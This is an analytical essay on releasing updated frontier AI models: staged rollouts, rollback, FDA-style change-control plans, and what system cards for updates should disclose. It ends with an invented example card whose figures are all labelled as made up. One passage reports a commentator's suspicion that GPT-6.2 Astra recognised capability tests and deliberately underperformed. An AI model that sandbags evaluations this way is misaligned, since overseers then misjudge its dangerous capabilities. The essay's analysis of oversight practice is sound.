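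The power to block a release is of little use if it belongs to the team that wants to launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages for a model: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use, and asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour during training.

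Reviewing a model before employees use it is fairly new. OpenAI described this review for GPT-6 Astra as a "blocking alignment evaluation process", which means that the company doesn't use a model that fails in its own work. This makes sense for agents, since they can delete files or steal passwords inside a company as easily as outside it, and a check made only before public release would come too late to prevent harm inside the company.

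OpenAI's description is less definite about who makes the final decision. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which leaves unclear which decisions these groups see. OpenAI said in 2024 that the board committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but the committee can only delay an update it knows about. OpenAI could simply send the committee every release that misses a pass mark, along with the testers' objections in their own words.

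A developer can also use these blocks before it has an update to release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept certain larger reinforcement learning runs on hold beyond its two-week training pause while it raised their safety and security requirements. It restarted the big run on 28 August. Finding a fault at this stage wastes some computing time, but it avoids a discovery the day before launch that could delay the release.

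### Releasing in stages, with a way back

The GPT-4o update reached all its users within two days. In a staged release, the developer gives the update to a small share of users, checks a fixed list of measures, and expands the release only if the results look acceptable. A schedule might go from 1% to 10% to 50% to everyone, with at least a week at each stage. The developer should base the size of the first stage on the rarest harm it needs to detect, using the kind of calculation above.

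People who watch live data tend to check it every day, which raises the number of false alarms. If a developer runs a test at the 5% level five times as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. This is acceptable for a safety measure, because a false alarm at the 1% stage only pauses the release briefly. It is worse for the developer to check every day until the difference happens to be small and then expand the release.

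Choosing early users at random is also important, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts and may include few teenagers, people in distress or speakers of less common languages. Volunteers' comments can reveal a strange tone early on, which would have been useful with GPT-4o, but their rate of bad experiences is a poor guide to the rate among other users.

Monitoring should continue after the last stage and include people outside the company. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* reports that Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested it with more than 4,000 prompts through its Youth AI Safety Institute. When testers explicitly disclosed crises, no alert reached a parent within an hour. ChatGPT referred people to crisis hotlines less often than before the launch, and in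 three categories of severe harm it fell short of the institute's benchmark of detecting 95% of cases.

OpenAI's own August scores for under-18s on self-harm were 0.987 for Sol and 0.977 for Luna. These scores don't contradict the other finding, because a model can avoid every forbidden statement and still fail to mention a hotline, and alerts to parents depend on software outside the weights. A team that monitored only the share of forbidden replies would have missed the problems with both hotline referrals and parental alerts.

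To withdraw an update, a developer needs the old weights, which are easy to keep. It also needs the system prompt, tools and safeguards that worked with those weights, and enough computers to serve everyone. Even though OpenAI still had the old version of GPT-4o, returning to it took about a day because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. A developer can shorten the return by leaving a few per cent of users on the old version for some weeks, which also provides a comparison group for monitoring.

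Editing the system prompt, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, is a faster emergency measure, but an untested prompt can introduce new faults.

Withdrawing an update isn't always possible or desirable. If a developer has published the weights, people will still have their copies. If the update repaired a serious fault, withdrawing it restores that fault, so the developer has to compare two faulty versions. Withdrawing an update also can't undo changes an agent has already made to someone's files.

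### Agreeing on the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software that manufacturers keep retraining. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its product and, if the FDA accepts it, can later make the changes described in the plan without another application.

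In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for three parts. The first two columns of the table illustrate them with a hypothetical program for detecting bleeding on brain scans, and the third shows a similar hypothetical plan for a chat model.

| Part of the plan | Brain-scan software | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain on images from new brands of scanner | Retrain for tone and refusals, with no new tools and no added biology or hacking data |
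| Modification protocol | Which data to use, how to test, the pass mark for missed bleeds, how the update reaches hospitals | Which tests to repeat, the margins, the reference version, the stages of release |
| Impact assessment | The program may miss bleeds in patients who are rare in the new data | The model may flatter more, refuse less or handle distress worse |

A change can't use this route if it isn't in the plan or fails the plan's tests, and the plan can't take a product beyond its intended use. The law also deals with small changes that add up. If a maker seeks approval for another product because it is equivalent to one with such a plan, the maker must compare it with the version the FDA cleared, as it was before any of the planned changes.

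Such a plan would be attractive for AI models because an outsider would examine the developer's pass marks before anyone knew the results. In return, the developer could quickly release updates that stayed within the plan. This would suit frequent small releases better than a full review each time, and would give the developer a reason to keep updates narrow.

A general chat model is harder to plan for than a brain-scan program because it has no single intended use. A brain-scan program has one job, and developers can check whether it still does that job with a few hundred well-chosen scans. Even narrow training can change a chat model's unrelated behaviour, so a plan for updating it would have to require tests far outside the intended change, and would still miss effects that nobody had foreseen. Such a plan would work best for modest changes to behaviour. Any update that might add dangerous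 capabilities would need a full assessment.

Under a related rule in the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning after release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider described in the original one. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or medical devices. The Act has no such procedure for the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT or Claude, and neither do the American state laws on frontier models.

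### The cost of waiting

Extra testing keeps people on the old version for longer, and OpenAI accepts that its new requirements slow down its releases. This delay can matter a great deal for safety when an update fixes something harmful, but hardly at all when the new version is only slightly better at programming.

OpenAI released such an update on 3 October 2025. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT's default model recognises distress and guides people towards help. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. Holding the update for a month of further tests would have left users with the old responses during that time.

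A developer can compare the two risks roughly. Let *B* be the number of bad replies per week from the old version, *r* the share that the update removes, and *D* the length of the delay in weeks. Waiting then costs

*r* · *B* · *D*

bad replies that the update would have prevented. Let *q* be the chance that the update has a serious hidden fault that the extra testing would catch, *H* the number of extra bad replies per week from that fault, and *T* the number of weeks before the developer would notice it and withdraw the update. Waiting then saves, on average,

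*q* · *H* · *T*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the old version gives 1,000 bad replies a week, the update removes 70% of them, and the tests take four weeks. Waiting for the tests would then allow 2,800 bad replies that the update would have prevented. Suppose also that the update has a 10% chance of a fault that would cause 10,000 bad replies a week. If the developer would notice the fault within a week, waiting prevents only 1,000 bad replies on average, so releasing now is better. If noticing it would take four weeks, waiting prevents 4,000 on average, so testing first is better.

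Good monitoring and quick rollback therefore reduce the need for long tests before a release, at least for this kind of harm. A staged release reduces that need further, because a fault at the 1% stage reaches only 1% of users. But staging also delays the benefits of a repair, so a developer might choose a larger first stage when it is confident that the old version is doing harm.

The comparison doesn't work when the harms differ in kind. A bad reply about self-harm may contribute to a death, and nobody should weigh that against a number of clumsy replies. If an update might give a novice real help with a biological weapon, *H* may be a single event that no later withdrawal can reverse, so a small *T* doesn't protect against it. For such dangers, the developer needs its evidence before the first stage, however urgent the repair.

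The argument is also easy to abuse, because nearly every update repairs something. A developer using it should be able to state which harm the old version is causing and how often, and should keep the repair separate from other changes. Releasing OpenAI's distress update quickly would have been hard to justify if it had also included six months of training in programming. A narrow update needs fewer tests and leaves fewer possible causes to investigate if something goes wrong.

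## Writing the system card for an updated model

A developer releasing an updated model has to explain to people outside the company what it tested and found. The system card should let them identify the version, see what changed in training, tell new results from carried-over ones, and compare the update with its reference version. System cards for updates have ranged from three to 244 pages.

### What a reader should be able to find out

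A date is the simplest way to identify a version. The chat model that OpenAI released on 23 November 2026 shares its number with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but Geekweek quotes OpenAI as calling it the 23 November version of GPT-6.2, which is clear enough. OpenAI's August card for GPT-5.6 distinguished the versions only by month, which would not have worked for GPT-6 Luna because it had two versions in October. The names software developers use often have no date. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that developers request GPT-6.1 Terra as "gpt-6.1-terra", so the model's card needs to state which version that name points to.

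OpenAI's cards tend to describe what training achieved and give few details of the training itself. The GPT-5.1 addendum describes the Instant model as more conversational and better at following instructions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions alignment improvements ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The mention of pre-training data suggests, but does not confirm, a new pre-training run.

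Developers have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret, but they would reveal little by stating which weights they started from, what kind of training they used, and whether the data covered biology or hacking. Readers need those facts to judge whether a carried-over result is still credible. The conditions of training can matter too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. A reader of the GPT-6.2 card might reasonably want to know how much of that model's training came before the change.

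Safeguards, like results, can carry over from an earlier system card. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI describes them as "largely the same" as GPT-5's, so readers can't tell what, if anything, differs. In August 2026, OpenAI stated that the updated GPT-5.6 models had the same set of safeguards as the July card describes, so readers can look them up there.

To compare two versions, readers need scores for both on the same test and some measure of uncertainty. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for Astra's fixed jailbreak test, but gave none in the addendum it published for a ChatGPT update the previous autumn.

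### Three pages on sensitive conversations

That addendum covered the October 2025 update that improved ChatGPT's handling of distress. OpenAI compared the 3 October version of GPT-5 Instant with the 15 August version on 13 categories of forbidden content, four sets of jailbreaks, six kinds of image prompt, and SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions. The table shows some of the results. Except in the last row, each score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies.

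| Test | 15 August | 3 October | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 | −90% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 | −95% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | −47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | −44% |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.785 | 0.910 | −58% |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 | −15% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | +12% |
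| Jailbreaks on violence | 0.942 | 0.968 | −45% |
| Planning attacks, with images | 1.000 | 0.995 | From none to 0.5% |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | 0.49 | 0.52 | +6% |

The new version did better on all four sets of jailbreaks and in every content category except extremism (12 of 13). OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but if the two versions were tested on separate samples, the drop on extremism would be significant only if each had answered about 7,900 prompts. The improvement on sexual exploitation would be significant with 62. So the drop is probably noise, and the improvement is probably real.

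OpenAI marked the two new tests with an asterisk and later ran them on the August version too. This is good practice because readers can see that the tests are new and how the old version scores on them. However, OpenAI built the tests from its existing models' failures, so the rise from 0.273 to 0.926 probably overstates the improvement.

Readers can't check OpenAI's main claim, that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80%, against these tables. The four scores on distress and self-harm imply reductions of 44% to 95%. OpenAI doesn't explain in the addendum how it measured the 65% to 80% reduction, and refers readers to a blog post for more about the work.

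The clearest regression was in factual accuracy. On 4,000 questions, wrong answers rose from 49% to 52% and correct answers fell from 46% to 44%. The rise in wrong answers has a *z* of about 2.7, although the scores are rounded, so the true value could be somewhat higher or lower. Better support for people in distress may well justify this loss, but OpenAI reports the numbers without commenting on them.

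The addendum also has no dangerous-capability results and doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was presumably carrying over GPT-5's ratings, and training a model to respond to distress is unlikely to make it better at biology. One sentence giving that reason would have let readers assess whether the ratings still applied. OpenAI doesn't explain why it used the 15 August version as the reference when GPT-5 had come out on 7 August, so readers trying to connect the addendum to the original card have to guess what changed in those eight days.

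OpenAI published all this on 27 October, 24 days after the update. It had good reason to release the update quickly, but that doesn't explain why the results came so late. The two new tests may not have been ready on 3 October, but OpenAI could probably have published the results of the older tests then and added the rest later.

### From addendum to full card

The GPT-5.1 addendum came out on 12 November 2025, the same day as the models. By then, OpenAI's standard pre-release review included tests of mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with both earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant, from August and October. The new model did better than the August version in every content category, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. A comparison with the August version alone would have shown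 only improvements.

OpenAI also included early results from live trials. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in offline tests but better in live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. OpenAI says the two measurements needn't agree, because the offline conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models. Most of the other live results had low confidence. OpenAI doesn't state how many users took part, so readers can't check these confidence levels.

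It made sense for OpenAI to list GPT-6.1 Terra's October 2026 addendum under GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reports that Terra reaches the Critical level in hacking and keeps the protections built for Astra, so OpenAI did not need to describe them again. But OpenAI compares Terra's behaviour with that of GPT-5.6 Terra, so a reader may need the addendum for the new model, the Astra card for its protections, and the GPT-5.6 card for its predecessor.

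OpenAI claims that Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and admit its limitations, but Help Net Security's report includes no scores for either behavior. The report does include error rates on prompts chosen to cause factual errors. The rate fell by 36.9 percentage points at low reasoning effort, from 53.6% to 16.7%, and by 18 points at maximum effort, to 4.3%. A system card that gave only one of these changes, without the effort setting, would mislead readers who use the other setting.

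OpenAI wrote a full card for GPT-6.2 and put several regressions in the opening summary, where a hurried reader will find them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in a test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also tightened the default restrictions, and it acknowledges that this makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Readers need both facts to understand what the model can do and how much of that ability most customers can use.

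OpenAI also published outside results that differ from its own. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on OpenAI's biology tests for the High level fell slightly, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. Two outside experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. thezvi suspects that Astra recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. That is speculation, but nobody could have raised the possibility from an addendum that gave only a rating.

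The choice of earlier model for comparison is still a problem in the GPT-6.2 card. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, the model Sol users already had, but the safety findings that thezvi and Infobae cite compare it with GPT-6 Astra. Customers upgrading from GPT-6.1 Sol can learn from these passages that their model got better at its work, but not whether it became safer or easier to jailbreak.

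Anthropic published a short addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 and, within a year, a 244-page system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In the longer card, Anthropic still carried over some conclusions about biology from Mythos Preview, so anyone checking them also has to look up that model's results.

| Document | Compared with | States | Omits or leaves to other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant of 15 August | Scores for both versions on content, jailbreaks, images and facts | Number of prompts, intervals, details of training, dangerous capabilities |
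| GPT-5.1 addendum, November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant of August and October, GPT-5 Thinking | Regressions in plain words, early results from live trials | Size of the trials, scores behind the danger ratings, details of training |
| GPT-6.1 Terra addendum, October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | By Help Net Security's account of the release, a Critical rating and better behaviour | Astra's protections, which are in the Astra card |
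| GPT-6.2 card, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Danger ratings, regressions, conflicting outside results | In the passages cited here, GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the causes of the regressions |
| Claude Opus 4.1 addendum, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Shortened tests in nearly every field, with reasons | Meaning of some ± values, effective-compute figure, new government tests |
| Claude Opus 4.8 card, May 2026 | Earlier Opus models and Mythos Preview | Extensive behaviour tests, reasons for fewer biology tests | New sessions with chemical weapons experts, for which it relies on Mythos Preview |

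### Correcting a card

A change log shows readers which mistakes a developer has corrected since publication. Anthropic used the one in its Claude 4 system card to correct reward-hacking figures for Opus 4 that would have distorted later comparisons.

OpenAI made six entries in the Astra card's change log in the four weeks after its release. The entry on Astra's misconfigured health test doesn't give the old or new scores or explain what was wrong with the settings. Readers can't tell from the log whether the correction was trivial, and would need a copy of the original card to find out.

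Other entries change how readers should interpret results that stayed the same. On 9 September, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that seeing no failures in them doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart about models that reason about how they will be graded, because it had caused confusion. These changes improve the card, but many people had presumably read it during its first six days.

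OpenAI also added appendices to the Astra card, for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and for its "dots" agents a week later. It had meanwhile updated some alignment tests, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, with a note in the main text. Someone who reads only the main text will therefore see scores from the old versions. Replacing those scores wouldn't have been better, because they are the ones people had at the time of the release, but printing both sets side by side would avoid the problem.

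A change log is useful only if it includes every substantial edit, even one made within hours of release. thezvi reports that on launch day OpenAI changed the GPT-6.2 card's wording about AI self-improvement, and paraphrases the change as from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". No score changed, but a policymaker could draw different conclusions from the two versions.

Launch announcements need the same care because more people read them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised some of Astra's published scores around the model's delayed announcement. A disclaimer there explains that each score is the highest at any reasoning effort. Reporting the highest score is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, but for factual accuracy it could make the model look better than it is, since the best results on different tests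 may come from different settings and no user gets all of them at once.

A good correction gives the date, the old and new values, the cause, and any conclusion that changes. If other cards used the wrong value, the developer should correct those too.

### Releases without a card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company wouldn't publish one because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. A month later, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, it put GPT-4.1's scores on a new web page for safety results. It also argued that the model didn't surpass o3 in intelligence or introduce new ways of interacting with it.

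This is a decent argument for carrying over the danger ratings from a stronger model, but not for leaving out behaviour results. Publishing a few pages of those results on the day of release would have taken little effort and answered most of the criticism.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google defended the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But it soon offered the experimental version to all Gemini app users. The label may describe how finished the developer considers a model, but it does not protect the model's users. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google maintained that it was keeping them.

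The best-documented case in 2026 is the dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no system card of its own. A developer can use one card for two products that share the same weights, but it needs to state there that the card covers both and explain why it expects the results to hold at the stronger setting.

A late card is more harmful when updates are frequent. The 7 October version of GPT-6 Luna was ChatGPT's free model for 22 days. If its card had taken 24 days to appear, as the addendum on sensitive conversations did, free users would have lost the model before the card came out. California's law now requires a report for some updates, but a developer that publishes a short card with every release doesn't have to argue about which ones qualify.

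### Short cards and long ones

The case for short cards is that people read them. At two minutes a page, the Opus 4.8 card takes more than eight hours to read. Even thezvi, who regularly reviews these documents, tries to skip the parts that look exactly as expected. Most readers skip far more, and many rely on reviews or news reports, which can confuse one model with another. Few users will learn about a regression disclosed on page 180.

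A short card is also quicker to write, which makes it more realistic to publish one for every update. And it can make the important comparison, between the old and new versions, easier to see. All the results in the October 2025 addendum fit into four small tables that show the two versions side by side.

Long system cards let readers check the developer's reasoning. Outsiders noticed the gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments about dangerous capabilities only because the companies had published those arguments in detail. The three-sentence section on capabilities in the GPT-5.1 addendum gave them almost nothing to examine. A developer that publishes only a summary also chooses which results to include and has an incentive to leave out unfavorable ones.

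A long system card can still explain its evaluations poorly. For example, it might omit the number of prompts behind its most important chart. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

The best arrangement is probably a long card after each full assessment and a one-page entry for every version in between, with links from each result to the details. The entry must list every important result the developer is relying on, including those it didn't measure again, because carried-over results are the easiest to omit.

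### A one-page entry for an invented update

In this example, a developer has trained a chat model called Heron 2 to give shorter, less flattering replies. "New" means the developer hadn't used the test for an earlier release, "repeated" means it ran an existing test on the new weights, and "carried over" means it is relying on an old result. All figures are invented.

**Heron 2, version of 12 May 2027**

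| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | heron-2-2027-05-12. The short name "heron-2" points to this version from 12 May. |
| Reference versions | 3 March 2027, which this version replaces, and 20 January 2027, the last to have a full assessment |
| Training | Further training from the 3 March weights: fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, both on chat style. No new pre-training and no biology, hacking or tool-use data. |
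| Other changes | None. The system prompt and outside safeguards are the same as in March. |
| What was tested | Behaviour: the released weights at default reasoning effort, without outside safeguards. Capability: a helpful-only version made from the released weights, at the highest effort. |
| Danger ratings | High in biology, below High in hacking and AI self-improvement, all unchanged |
| Known regression | More factual errors. The head of safety accepted this in writing on 10 May in return for less flattery. |
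| Unsettled | Self-harm. These conversations stay on the 3 March version until the developer has run 2,000 simulated conversations with each version. |
| Withdraw if | Serious errors in a weekly sample of health answers rise by half compared with the 3 March version |
| Corrections | None so far |

The first six rows of the next table give failure rates and the last three give scores on dangerous capabilities, so a higher number is worse in every row. The upper limit is the largest increase since March that is plausible given the results. The developer set the margins before testing.

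| Test | Status | January | March | May | Upper limit on the increase | Margin and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, 1,000 prompts | New, run on all three versions | 15.0% | 18.0% | 9.0% | −7.2 points | 1 point, passed |
| Harmful requests answered, 2,500 prompts | Repeated | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 0.4 points | 1 point, passed |
| Harmless requests refused, 2,500 prompts | Repeated | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.6 points | 1 point, passed |
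| Replies with a factual error, 2,500 prompts | Repeated | 7.6% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 2.3 points | 2 points, missed |
| Successful jailbreaks, 1,000 attacks on each version | Repeated, with fresh attacks | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 1.2 points | 1.5 points, passed |
| Self-harm, 400 simulated conversations with each version | Repeated | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 3.3 points | 2 points, not settled |
| Virology, 350 questions | Repeated | 37.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 3.5 points | 5 points, passed |
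| Hacking, 80 puzzles | Repeated | 66.3% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 7.4 points | 10 points, passed |
| Debugging AI research, 100 faults | Repeated | 30.0% | 31.0% | 32.0% | 6.5 points | 10 points, passed |

The developer didn't run two slow tests again.

| Test | Status | Old result | Why it should still hold | Stop relying on it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long attack on a simulated network | Carried over from 20 January 2027 | 1 success in 20 attempts | No training on hacking or tools since then, and little change on the hacking puzzles | The puzzle score rises more than 10 points above January's |
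| Laboratory trial with novices | Carried over from Heron 1, October 2026 | Substantial help to novices | A stronger successor would probably help them at least as much, so the High safeguards stay in place | A new trial, due to start in August 2027, gives a different result |
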